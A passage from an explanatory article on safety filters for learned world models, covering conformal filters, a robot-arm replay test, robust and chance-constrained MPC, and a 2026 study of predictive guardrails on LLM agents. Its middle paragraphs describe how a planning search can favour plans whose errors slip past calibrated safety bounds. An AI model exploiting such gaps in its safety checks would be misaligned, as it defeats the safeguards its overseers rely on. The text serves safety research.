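The filter adjusts $q$, up to a fixed maximum, so that about 20 percent of errors exceed $q$. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. This works when smaller errors come before an accident, but is less useful if the first large error is the accident.

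In a hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with four filters, 480 runs in total. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. Because the replayed actions were fixed, the test doesn't show how a controller would respond after an intervention. In a simulated task with a full controller, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the model's timing was wrong, but it often stalled.

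The guarantee for this filter limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the simulated task, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 47 percent of the steps in a 100-step episode. For very long episodes, the limit approaches 30 percent. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee. It also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning they could have come from the same source in any order. The filter's interventions can break this assumption if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

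### Robust and chance-constrained planning

Control engineers build the margin into the planning problem in two main ways. Robust MPC requires a plan to satisfy the constraint for every error up to a given size, and chance-constrained MPC requires the plan to satisfy it with a given probability:

$$G(\hat z_t+e)\le 0\;\;\text{for all }\|e\|\le r_t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P\big(G(z_t)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

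In the pillar example, limiting the chance of contact at one step to 1 percent requires a margin of 23 centimetres. To keep the chance below 1 percent over 25 steps, the planner can allow 0.04 percent per step, which requires 34 centimetres. To calculate these margins, the designer must know the error distribution for the plans the planner chooses. LeCun's slides allow for planning against either the worst or the average outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a limit on the average can still permit a few severe violations.

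The error bound $r_t$ of a learned model isn't known in advance, so *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) estimates it from data with conformal prediction and uses it for robust MPC in latent space. The method also calibrates the network that checks the constraints, which can be wrong even when the predicted state is right. The paper reports that the method is safer and reaches more goals than the planners it was compared with. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) combines diffusion planning in a latent world model with conformal prediction. It also treats useful visual predictions and reliable constraint checks as separate requirements.

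Like the filters' guarantees, these conformal bounds assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, which may not be true of the plans a search selects. If a bound holds for 95 percent of randomly drawn plans, about 450 of 9,000 candidates can exceed it, and the search may favour those. Calibrating on plans that the planner has selected and executed would help, but the new margin changes which plans it selects, so the designer may have to calibrate again.

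Experiments have not yet shown how strongly planners exploit errors in safety constraints. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based and sampling planners that used safety margins in a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their future reward by about the same amount, and the paper found no evidence that combining a gradient-based method with MPPI, a sampling method, exploited the model more than sampling alone. However, the test did not measure missed violations, and some violations still occurred with the larger margins.

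*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests guardrails on agents built from large language models. A world model predicts whether a proposed action will lead to a risky state and which rules it would break. Giving these predictions more influence over the agent's actions didn't steadily improve safety. Using them as constraints protected some agents, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The extra checks also required much more computation and could reduce task completion.
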